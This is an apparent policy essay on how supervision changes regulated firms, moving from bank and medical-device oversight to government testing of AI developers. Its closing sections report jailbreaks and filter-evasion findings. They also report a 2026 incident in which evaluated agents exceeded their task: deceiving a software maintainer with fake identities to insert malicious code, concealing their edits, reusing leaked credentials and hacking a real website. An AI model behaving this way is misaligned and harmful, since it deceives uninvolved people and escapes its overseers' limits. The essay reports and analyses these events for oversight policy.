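The study's evidence against capital requirements and investor pressure as causes is more convincing than its evidence for what did cause the change. Supervisors demanded no extra capital, and banks with little capital reacted much like banks with plenty. The contacts weren't public, and the effect was no stronger at banks that investors watch closely.

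A confidential message can therefore change a bank without a fine, a capital charge or publicity. But every contact began with a data check, so the bank knew that officials had found something. The central bank also inspects each institution every one to three years and can impose sanctions, which gives a bank reason to answer an email. AISI could send a developer a similar email, but it receives no regular filings to check for discrepancies and has no right to inspect a company that doesn't reply. The EU AI Office is closer to the central bank's position because it has legal powers.

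### A stress test that banks had to argue about

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In the EU's 2016 test, banks made the first estimate themselves, using their own models and a common scenario. The ECB compared the results with estimates from its own models and from other banks, and raised a "flag" wherever a bank's figure differed materially. The bank then had to accept the ECB's view or explain its own. This could take up to three rounds between April and July, and in the last one the ECB told banks with unconvincing explanations to comply.

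Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, compared 63 tested banks with 69 untested ones in the year before and the year after the test. They measured credit risk by the average risk weight of a bank's lending. Regulators give safe loans a low weight and risky loans a high one. The tested banks' average was about 44% before the test, and it then fell by 4.2 percentage points more than the untested banks' average.

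Banks with more flags than the median cut their average risk weight by 5.6 points more than the other tested banks. In a World Bank blog post of the same title, two of the study's authors explain that a bank without flags had, in principle, no further contact with supervisors. All the tested banks had worked through the same scenario, so the main difference between the two groups was how much they had to argue about the results.

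Kok and colleagues also looked for other explanations. The authorities published detailed results for only about half of the tested banks in the study, and those banks didn't reduce their risk significantly more than the rest. Banks that received higher capital guidance afterwards didn't either. If investors' reactions or capital charges had been the main cause, at least one of these groups should have reduced its risk significantly more.

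A test may therefore work partly by making a bank discuss its forecasts with supervisors. To defend an optimistic forecast, the bank must first find out why its model produced it. Kok and colleagues suggest that such exchanges can strengthen a bank's risk managers against colleagues who earn money by taking risks, and that supervisors can pass on good practice from other banks, but they observed neither effect directly. The ECB also chose where to raise flags, so a bank with many flags may simply have had more to correct. Kok and colleagues found no link between the number of flags and a bank's earlier level of risk, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

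The result also calls for caution because the average tested bank was more than 30 times the size of the average untested one, though it holds when banks of more similar size are compared. A bank can also lower its average risk weight by adding safe assets while keeping its risky ones, and the share of bad loans didn't change significantly. But two separate measures of how likely the banks were to fail did improve. The finding on capital is specific to Europe, where the 2016 test had no pass mark and only informed the ECB's guidance. In the US, where the link between tests and capital requirements was tighter, other researchers have found that the requirements did matter.

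The version published two years later, by Kok and colleagues (2023), adds that supervisors' scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk management culture. This makes sense, since discussing a faulty model achieves little unless somebody at the bank understands the criticism and has the authority to act on it. But it also means that supervisors' questions help the worst-run banks least.

AI testers could copy the useful part of this procedure with little effort. Before a test, the developer would predict how many hours its safeguards would withstand an expert attacker. If they failed much sooner, the developer would have to explain why its estimate was wrong, which could reveal more than the flaw the attacker used. Testers wouldn't need legal power if the developer agreed to this. If the European result carries over, though, the procedure would do little at a developer whose safety staff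 have no influence.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the unfinished agreement

On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the authorities closed it the next day. For years, its supervisors had been sending it written findings, each describing a problem the bank had to correct. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 since 2019. In April 2023, it reported that 31 findings were still open when the bank failed, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023).

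The supervisors were less perceptive than these numbers suggest. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bank's bonds, and its depositors were unusually likely to withdraw their money at the same time. Yet of the 31 findings the Federal Reserve lists, 13 concern computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concern liquidity (the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back), and only one concerns interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they didn't issue a finding about them until November 2022.

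| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Sent the bank six findings on liquidity |
| Autumn 2021 | Considered rating its governance "deficient", but waited |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | Issued the "deficient" rating |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued the finding on interest rate risk |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned their own superiors that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
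| 10 March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank closed |

The Federal Reserve had the power to act. Under its own rules, a "deficient" rating normally led to an informal enforcement agreement, in which a bank commits to specific corrections. Supervisors held back in 2021 because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and they thought they needed more evidence to contradict that rating. Staff described pressure from policymakers to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

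The bank also received mixed messages. Supervisors rated its liquidity "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. In 2021 they told it to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they doubted that policymakers would support it. After seeing supervisors drop one threatened agreement, managers had little reason to act quickly on the next list of findings.

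When its own models showed too much risk, the bank changed the assumptions to make the risk look smaller. An ECB-style challenge is meant to catch this, but it works only if the supervisor insists on an answer. The Federal Reserve concluded that individual examiners often identified the core problems but "failed to take collective action".

The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision puts part of the blame on policies introduced by earlier leaders. Critics reply that supervisors who issued 54 findings were assertive enough but concentrated on procedures instead of the risks that destroyed the bank. The list of findings supports the critics, while the table supports the Federal Reserve's account of delay. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's separate Office of Inspector General, leaned towards the critics in one recommendation, which called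 for guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess both future risks and relevant financial indicators.

### Credit Suisse and the limits of pressure

Credit Suisse failed despite close supervision. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA (2023), carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act, classing 113 of them as high-risk or critical. Since 2012 it had also issued nine reprimands and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. In 2022, officials met the chair and top executives several times a month, and sometimes several times a week. Clients still lost confidence, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities supported a takeover by UBS to prevent the bank's insolvency.

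FINMA's words had some effect, most clearly on bonuses. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes its legal basis for forcing cuts as so weak that it expected to lose in court. FINMA applied pressure instead, and Credit Suisse cut its planned bonuses for 2021 from 2.5 billion Swiss francs to 2 billion. For 2022 the bank cut them from 1.75 billion to 1 billion, but it also set up a scheme worth up to 500 million francs for meeting strategic targets and another worth 350 million to retain staff. Together these exceeded the 750 million it had cut, although FINMA says the total was still lower than the year before.

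Pressure did much less to change how the bank was run. In 2021 FINMA told a new chair, António Horta-Osório, about its concerns over the bank's attitude to risk. He responded by telling employees that each of them was primarily a risk manager, but he resigned after an internal investigation before his measures had their full effect. After two large scandals that year, FINMA wrote to the bank that it doubted the executives could manage the business in difficult situations. The bank had replaced 11 of the 13 executives by the last quarter of 2022, too late to win back its clients.

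FINMA concludes that it needed more power. It couldn't impose fines or routinely publish its enforcement cases, and Switzerland had no rules making named executives accountable for particular parts of a bank. A Swiss legal commentary from CDBF is titled *FINMA's admission of helplessness*. But FINMA had an obvious interest in blaming the law for the loss of one of Switzerland's two largest banks, and it already had considerable powers. It had ordered Credit Suisse to hold extra capital, restricted some of its business and intervened in its governance.

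Fines probably would not have changed the bank either. FINMA lists fines and losses among the causes of Credit Suisse's reduced capital, so the bank was already paying heavily for its mistakes without correcting their causes. Publicity might have put more pressure on shareholders, who approved the pay reports every year, but it could also have frightened clients sooner.

Credit Suisse seems to have lacked, most of all, managers who could turn criticism into lasting change, the condition that Kok and colleagues identified. FINMA found serious deficiencies in risk management behind almost all the bank's problems. It also reprimanded the bank several times between 2014 and 2019 for giving it inadequate information, and supervisors can't have a useful conversation with a bank that withholds the facts. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, an earlier and firmer order might have helped, because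 the problems were narrower and the supervisors hadn't yet used their powers.

These failures are consistent with the Brazilian and European studies, which measure average effects. Those effects can be substantial even if a few banks ignore everything they hear. The two collapsed banks are also a biased sample, because banks that listen don't become the subject of inquiries. The requests differed too, since reporting a bad loan accurately is much easier than abandoning a profitable strategy or replacing most of a bank's executives. It is unsurprising that an email can get a bank to correct its loan reports when years of meetings can fail to change its strategy or leadership.

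The number of problems a supervisor has recorded is weak evidence of its influence. FINMA's 382 points show how much its inspectors found, but judging their effect also requires knowing how many the bank fixed, how quickly, and whether they came back. The same applies to the dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI has found in AI models. A tester without legal power could at least agree a deadline with the developer for each serious finding and report any left unfixed after it, as long as doing so didn't help attackers.

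### American supervision since 2025

American regulators have since responded mainly to the complaint that examiners spend too much time on procedures. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles telling its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank holding company with only one of the milder "deficient" ratings still counts as well managed, and it dropped the presumption that such a rating leads to enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had exactly one such rating. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's new limits on what examiners may criticise and the pause in some cyber examinations in May 2026 were similar changes.

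The new approach could have helped at Silicon Valley Bank if it had moved interest rates and liquidity to the top of a shorter list. But examiners there delayed because they thought they needed more proof, and a higher bar for criticism gives examiners another reason to wait. Problems with a board or an internal audit team are also hard to express as a financial risk until they cause losses. Those were the problems that mattered at Credit Suisse, which met its capital and liquidity requirements throughout.

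## What medical device regulators learned from advising makers and inspecting them

Bank supervisors often advise a bank and check up on it in the same conversation, so it is hard to separate the effects of each. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the two jobs more clearly. Its reviewers answer device makers' questions, and its investigators visit the factories. The FDA's power to keep a device off the market backs both, but advice and inspection at least leave separate records.

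### Asking the FDA before applying

The FDA gives this advice through its Q-Submission programme, which *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) explains. The main type of request is a Pre-Submission. For example, a company developing an insulin pump might be unsure whether its planned laboratory tests will satisfy the FDA. It would send the agency a description of the pump, its intended use, a summary of their earlier dealings and a list of specific questions.

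The FDA recommends that a company seeking its feedback limit the request to three or four substantial topics, such as cybersecurity or the statistics of a clinical trial, and seven to ten questions in all. The company can ask whether a test it has designed is adequate, but it can't expect officials to design the test, and it can't ask them to review the results before it formally applies. The agency finds that its feedback works best when a company asks for it before running the planned tests.

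FDA staff take up to 15 days to check that the request is complete, and the agency aims to reply in writing within 70 days. If the company also wants a meeting, which normally lasts an hour, the FDA sends the written reply at least five days beforehand. After the meeting, the company drafts the minutes and the FDA corrects them. If they can't agree on what happened, the final minutes record the disagreement. Anyone with access to the file can later use these records to check whether the company did what the FDA advised.

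The advice commits the FDA more than it commits the company. The company can ignore it, although it should explain why in its application. The FDA doesn't promise to approve the device, but it intends to stand by its advice unless an important new issue arises, such as a risk revealed by new research or a change in what the device is for. Officials who change their advice have to document the reason and get a manager's agreement. A company about to pay for an expensive trial therefore has some assurance that the FDA won't later reject the trial's design. AISI can't offer developers similar assurance, because it doesn't decide whether they may sell their models.

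Demand for the advice has grown. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency received 3,383 Pre-Submissions in the 2020 financial year and 4,502 in 2025. The 2025 figure exceeded the 4,151 applications it received that year through 510(k), its most used approval route, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale. A company can send several Pre-Submissions, so these figures don't show how many companies take part. Still, companies wouldn't keep asking if they found the answers useless. Draft terms for 2028 to 2032 would add a faster, 45-day reply to follow-up questions, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a summary by the consultancy Innolitics. The terms also include a target of answering 90% of ordinary Pre-Submissions within 70 days, for up to 5,000 a year, so the negotiators seem to expect demand to keep growing.

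### Whether the advice improves anything

The FDA answered 99% of the Pre-Submissions from the 2024 financial year on time, but this figure doesn't show whether its advice led makers to change their devices.

The FDA figure closest to an outcome measure is the average time from a 510(k) application to a decision. It rose from 127 days for 2023 applications to 139 days for 2024 applications, missing a target of 124 days, while the number of Pre-Submissions also rose. This trend is weak evidence either way about whether advice improves applications. Large improvements might have made decisions faster, but companies may seek advice mostly about their most difficult devices, and the total includes time that companies spend answering the FDA's questions.

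Comparing similar applications with and without earlier advice would be more informative. The FDA links an application to an earlier request for advice only if the company cites the request in its cover letter. It warns that if the company doesn't, it may leave the device out of any future analysis of the programme's effectiveness. Companies that followed the advice have more reason to cite it, so that analysis could still make the programme look more effective than it is.

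Researchers have studied the question more closely for medicines. The European Medicines Agency gives drug companies scientific advice on how to design their trials, and later assesses their applications. Jan Regnström and colleagues examined 188 applications that ended in a decision or a withdrawal between 2004 and 2007. In 59 cases, the company had received advice on what the main trial would measure, what it would compare the drug with, or which statistical methods it would use. These applications succeeded about as often as the others, but almost all of the 39 that followed the advice succeeded, compared with fewer than a third of the 20 that didn't.

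Following the advice may not itself have tripled a company's chances, because large companies were more likely both to follow advice and to win approval. A company with a weak drug may also have avoided the recommended trial because it expected the drug to fail. And since the agency both gave the advice and assessed the result, it was likely to prefer trials designed as it had suggested.

A later study of the same agency, by Matthias Hofer and colleagues (2015), comes closer to showing that advice changes what companies do. They compared companies' original trial plans with the trials the companies eventually ran, and found that companies had changed most of the plans the agency objected to. But all of these companies eventually needed approval. The study is good evidence that companies listen to an adviser who will later judge their product, but it can't show how they would respond to an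 adviser without that role.

### The implants that passed their audits

European device makers dealt mostly with private certifiers, and the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, showed how little some of them examined. The French health products regulator, Afssaps, describes the system in its *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012). The maker chose its own certifier from an official European list. For high-risk devices, the certifier reviewed the design documents and audited the maker's quality system, then generally returned once a year. The maker had to tell the certifier before changing any raw material. The law didn't require the certifier to send its audit reports to the authorities automatically.

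PIP's certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland, and PIP's silicone implants received their European safety mark in 1997. The approved filling was a gel made from silicones supplied by the American company NuSil. PIP secretly filled some of the implants with its own mixture of materials that their manufacturers had not intended for medical use.

The European Court of Justice later considered a German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland. According to its 2017 judgment, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The records could have shown that PIP was buying the wrong silicone, and a laboratory could have analysed the gel. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to examine records, test devices or visit unannounced unless they had evidence that a device might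 not comply.

Officials who monitored PIP from a distance did no better. Howe (2012), in *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants*, reviewed how the British regulator had handled reports of ruptured implants. The regulator's data were incomplete, and some had passed through PIP itself. In 2007 the regulator raised concerns about PIP's handling of these reports with PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which replied that it had looked into them and that PIP had improved its practices. The regulator itself suspected a problem with the implant's shell. Howe, a health minister reviewing his own department and its agency, concluded that the regulator had no reason to doubt the certifier's reassurance.

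In late 2009 Afssaps noticed an abnormal rise in early ruptures. Its inspectors visited PIP's premises from 16 to 18 March 2010 and found that the gel differed from the one in the company's files. The agency suspended sales on 29 March. By then about 40,000 women in Britain had PIP implants, according to the health secretary's statement in *Wednesday 11th January 2012* (Parallel Parliament, 2012). The government's *Update on PiP breast implants* later added about 7,000 women to that figure, because implants made before 2001 might also contain the unauthorised gel.

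In three days on site, French officials found what years of audits had missed. Being on site wasn't enough by itself, though, since they had also inspected the company in 1996 and 2001. In 2010 they had the rupture reports to guide them, and they compared the product with the paperwork, much as the Italian bank inspectors had checked the loan files. PIP was committing fraud, so we can learn less from the case about companies that are merely careless or mistaken. But a certifier could have caught PIP by analysing one affected implant from a hospital shelf, whether or not it announced its visits.

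### Surprise visits and product samples

The European Commission (2013) responded by recommending that certifiers visit makers without notice, in addition to their regular audits, and visit important suppliers where that would work better. The trade publication MedTech Intelligence reports that these surprise audits were to take place at least every three years, with at least two auditors for at least a day, at the maker's expense. According to Team-NB (2015), an association of certifiers, the auditors were to review files and test the device where necessary to establish that it complied.

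This was formally only advice, but the European Commission also asked national authorities to consider whether a certifier was ready to make unannounced visits when authorising it or renewing its authorisation. A certifier that ignored the advice therefore risked its business. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices then made surprise audits compulsory, though the minimum is only one every five years. During these audits, certifiers must also test samples from the production line or from devices already on the market.

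*FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025) reports that the FDA typically inspects American factories without notice but has usually warned foreign ones. In *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, FDA officials Miller and Zeta write that the share of the agency's India office inspections that were unannounced rose from 47% in the 2025 financial year to 87% in the first part of 2026. In China, the share rose from 19% to 61%. They consider surprise visits better at revealing a factory's true quality, but they don't report what the additional visits found.

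Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether unannounced inspections find more problems. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* reports that 16.2% of unannounced inspections of food plants in Finland ended in a poor grade (C), against 6.5% of announced ones. The differences were largest for things a manager could fix the day before, such as displaying the last inspection report, cleaning the storerooms and giving staff proper work clothes. At dairies, however, the top grade was slightly more common on unannounced visits. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports a Danish trial in which surprise visits to hospitals found no more problems than announced ones.

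Unannounced inspections probably matter most when a company can hide a problem quickly and easily. PIP could keep the wrong silicone out of sight for a day, whereas a hospital can't retrain its nurses overnight. AI developers could change some things almost as fast as PIP did. A developer that knows when a test will happen could tighten its filters beforehand and relax them afterwards, since strict filters also block harmless requests. A tester with an ordinary customer account could check for this at any time, much as a certifier can buy a device on the open market.

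### Whether inspections predict recalls

Companies have to report recalls to the FDA, so researchers can check whether the plants that worried inspectors later had more recalls. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) covers 4,767 inspections of American device plants and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006. After each inspection, the FDA decides whether the plant needs no action, should correct problems voluntarily, or faces official action. In this sample, 45% of inspections led to no action and 16% to official action.

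They used a Cox model to estimate how a plant's risk of a recall at any given moment depended on a set of characteristics. These included the result of its last inspection, the number of products it made, how risky those products were, its recent recalls, and how often the same investigator had been there before.

Inspection results predicted recalls reliably when the investigator was new to the plant, but less reliably as the same person kept returning. Whatever the result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is less certain because the sample includes only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

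Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards as managers and investigators become familiar with each other. Critics of permanent supervisory teams have the same worry. In the online appendix, Ball, Siemsen and Shah found that neither a plant's previous inspection result nor its recent recalls predicted whether it got a returning investigator, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the FDA sends investigators back to plants it already considers troublesome. The pattern also held when they allowed for differences between individual investigators. Returning investigators became worse at telling good plants from bad ones, but they don't seem to have become more lenient overall, since they weren't significantly less likely to call for official action.

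According to the appendix, the investigator had also made the previous inspection in 73% of repeat visits. Each of these back-to-back visits was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. When somebody else had inspected the plant in between, a return visit was associated with a risk about 40% lower. Knowing a plant may therefore help, provided that another investigator also inspects it from time to time. A supervisor of AI developers could keep a permanent team at each developer and have people from another team do every second examination, which would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole team.

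INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, estimates that rotating investigators would reduce recalls by about 100 a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. At about $8,000 for each recall avoided, that would be very cheap. The estimate is a projection from past data, and it assumes that investigators' familiarity with the sites they inspect caused the extra recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because an honest company may recall a device that a careless one would leave on sale.

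The study shows that a fresh investigator can identify the plants at higher risk of recalls. It can't show how much safer an inspection makes a plant, because it has no comparison group of uninspected plants.

The pandemic provided something closer to an experiment, though with medicines rather than devices. The FDA paused its on-site inspections for reasons unrelated to the quality of particular factories. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports on an analysis of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which concluded that the pause may have harmed drug quality. The conclusion is rightly tentative, because the pandemic also disrupted factories' staff and supplies, which could have lowered quality even if inspections had continued.

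### Certifying the company instead of the product

Software makers complained that they updated their products too often for the FDA to review every version. In 2017 the agency chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot program called precertification. The FDA would assess how each company worked, including its attention to patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could then bring lower-risk software to market with a lighter review, or none, and would report how the software performed in use.

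The FDA's pilot resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI developers as organisations. It ended in 2022 and was too small to show whether companies with good procedures reliably make safe software. PIP is a reason to doubt that they do, since it had a certified quality system the whole time it was selling the wrong gel. The FDA also concluded that it couldn't run such a scheme properly under existing law and would need new powers from Congress. A supervisor who examines an AI developer's procedures would have to test some of its models too.

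Congress has since given the FDA a narrower way to deal with frequent updates. A maker can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make to a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA strongly recommends discussing such plans in a Pre-Submission first. With an approved plan, the FDA still examines the product, but neither side has to go through a review of every update. This works only for changes the maker can foresee.

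Britain's medicines and devices regulator has tried combining advice with trials. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, in which companies with AI medical products work with officials, certifiers and the health service on a specific regulatory problem and try out solutions. Taking part doesn't amount to approval. One of the five products in the first group was a Philips system that drafts the summary of a radiology report, which raises the question of how to detect made-up statements in the draft.

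The Airlock is probably more useful as a way for officials to learn than as evidence about companies. Only a few companies took part, all of them volunteers, and each received advice and testing together. But a regulator can't give very useful advice until it knows what to ask for, and working through a real product is a quick way to find out.

### Approval, updates and recalls in AI

Device makers ask the FDA for advice because they need its permission to sell. Most frontier developers can release a model without such approval, so an adviser has to be useful to them in some other way. The MONITOR Act, proposed in Congress, would put developers in a position more like that of device makers, giving them good reason to ask what the regulator wanted. Without such a law, the popularity of the FDA's Q-Submission programme is a poor guide to how many developers would seek advice, and an even poorer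 one to how many would follow it.

Timing would be a problem even with an approval law. A 70-day wait for advice is tolerable for a device that takes years to develop, but the White House's June 2026 order envisaged government access to a new model for only 30 days, less than half as long. Advice on general methods, such as how to measure whether safeguards work, could arrive before a particular model exists, but advice on the model itself would have to come within days.

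Medical devices also change less after release than AI models do. Implants made in March should be the same as those made in February, so a sample from one batch is good evidence about the next. An AI developer can change a model's filters or instructions overnight. A plan agreed in advance could cover routine filter updates, but it would be much less useful for a new model whose abilities surprise its developer.

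Finally, AI has no equivalent of the recall records used to check the investigators' judgement. If developers had to report serious safeguard failures in a standard form, researchers could eventually compare those reports with what testers had said before release. This would show whether testers' concerns predicted failures, as investigators' concerns on their first visit to a plant predicted recalls.

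## What government testing has changed at AI developers

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a blog post describing weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had found in its products and how it had responded. These posts are the closest equivalent for AI developers to the public record left by a medical device recall. Neither institute could order a company to fix anything, so these cases show what testers can achieve with access but no legal power.

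### What the testers found

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses websites and completes tasks for its user. CAISI had early access to it and kept attacking it after its release in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

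AISI concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began testing them in May 2025, continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It says the testers found weaknesses in these filters before and after release.

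| Finding | Tester | What the company did | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreaks of the system that monitors for biological misuse | AISI | Used them to measure and strengthen the monitoring | OpenAI |
| Settings that let harmful material through without triggering moderation | AISI | Changed the product's configuration | OpenAI |
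| False statements that misled the filters | CAISI or AISI | Patched the weakness | Anthropic |
| Disguised requests that the filters didn't recognise | CAISI or AISI | Improved detection | Anthropic |
| A universal jailbreak that evaded the usual detection methods | CAISI or AISI | Restructured the safeguard | Anthropic |

The last of these is the most impressive response, because Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address a class of weaknesses instead of patching it against one jailbreak. But the improvement was still to the filters the testers had attacked, much as Portuguese banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had covered.

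OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have known about these flaws before the testing. Testing has its clearest advantage over advice and legal power when it finds flaws that developers don't know about.

The companies might have found the flaws eventually without the government. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report weaknesses. But customers were already using ChatGPT Agent when its two flaws were found, so OpenAI's own checks had missed them. Somebody else, possibly a criminal, would probably have discovered them later.

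Most of the repairs also seem to have been fairly easy. OpenAI took a day to fix the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and neither company describes giving up a valuable feature or postponing a launch. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that required sacrifices like these.

### How much of the testing was also advice

AISI's staff met OpenAI's about once a week while AISI was testing OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal policies on biological misuse and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. OpenAI also built special configurations in response to AISI's results so that the next tests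 could go further.

Anthropic's relationship with the two institutes began with consultations and later included regular testing. The company gave testers descriptions of how its safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on forbidden content. The testers commented on what evidence Anthropic needed to support its claims about risk, how it monitored released models and how quickly it could respond to a problem. Their advice was probably better because they had spent months attacking the filters.

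The ChatGPT Agent case comes closest to showing the effect of testing alone. CAISI showed OpenAI an attack that worked, and OpenAI fixed the flaws almost at once. Regular meetings would have had little effect on that decision, although early access had helped CAISI learn how the product worked. The effect of testing is much harder to isolate in AISI's work on biological safeguards. Some of AISI's findings led OpenAI to retrain filters or change how it enforced its rules, but OpenAI's engineers also worked directly with AISI's technical staff on specific problems.

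OpenAI and Anthropic both think ongoing work finds more flaws than one-off tests. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this, since a team with only a few days might have stopped when the flaws looked harmless.

The companies also have a commercial reason to prefer longer collaborations to single tests. OpenAI didn't tie AISI's testing to any particular launch, which suits a developer that doesn't want a launch to depend on the result. Neither company gives figures comparing what testers found in single tests and in longer collaborations. The FDA's investigators became worse at predicting recalls as they returned to the same plant, so a developer with long-standing testers should still occasionally invite new ones.

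### Whether the safeguards became stronger

According to OpenAI, AISI believes that OpenAI's full set of biological safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer of 2025. By the end of the summer, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while developing it. A real attacker who set off that many would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

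This judgement is more useful than a count of repaired flaws, because it describes how hard the whole system had become to break. But the testers made it about their own work, and the company whose product they had tested published it. AISI also had information and privileges that attackers lack, including an exemption from account bans. OpenAI points out that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover, so fixing them may have prevented less harm than the number of reports suggests.

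The companies also chose what to disclose. They published on the same day and AISI posted its own account the next day, so the three probably coordinated. OpenAI writes that "some" of AISI's reports led to each kind of fix but doesn't give a total, and neither company lists findings that it rejected or decided not to act on. Their accounts therefore show that government testing sometimes improves a safeguard, but not what share of the findings led to a change.

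The AI Security Institute (AISI) still finds weaknesses in every system it tests. In 2025 it reported that models took much longer to jailbreak than before, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique gives developers a new attack to defend against, but it also means that having repaired many flaws is poor evidence that few remain.

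AISI still breaks every system it tests, but this does not show that testing has failed. Its attacks have improved along with the defences, and a safeguard can be worth having even if an expert can eventually defeat it. The larger problem is that the models are becoming more dangerous. In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. AISI also found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of only the internet. If a model becomes much more useful to attackers, its safeguards have to become much stronger to keep the public as safe as before.

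Even without a group of untested frontier developers, researchers could make comparisons within a single developer. AISI could list ten areas of possible misuse, choose five at random, report weaknesses only in those five, and measure the safeguards in all ten after six months. If the five chosen areas had improved much more than the others, AISI's reports would be the most likely reason. Weaknesses in the other five would go unreported during that time, so this would be acceptable only where a weakness could do limited damage.

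### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was running a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. The evaluation compared an older simulation with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents also acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

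In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and files it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

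AISI hasn't found evidence of any resulting real-world harm. But it admits that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people, rather than a reliable technical barrier, stopped them. Those people had never agreed to take part in a test.

The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

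AISI's choices made the incident more likely. It had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do without them. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the agents couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that AISI's technical account lists five possible contributing factors, including the lack of explicit instructions about what agents must not do online. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes don't fully explain the incident, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

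The AI Security Institute (AISI) promised three changes before it would resume its riskiest tests, and reported on 1 October that it had made them with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI also monitors tests as they run, to flag or block actions outside the task. It reconsidered how it designs evaluations, having promised to check that agents can solve each one by the intended route.

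The developers changed their procedures too. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review was also a response to a test run by Irregular, a private security company. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. A model then broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the test's fictional target.

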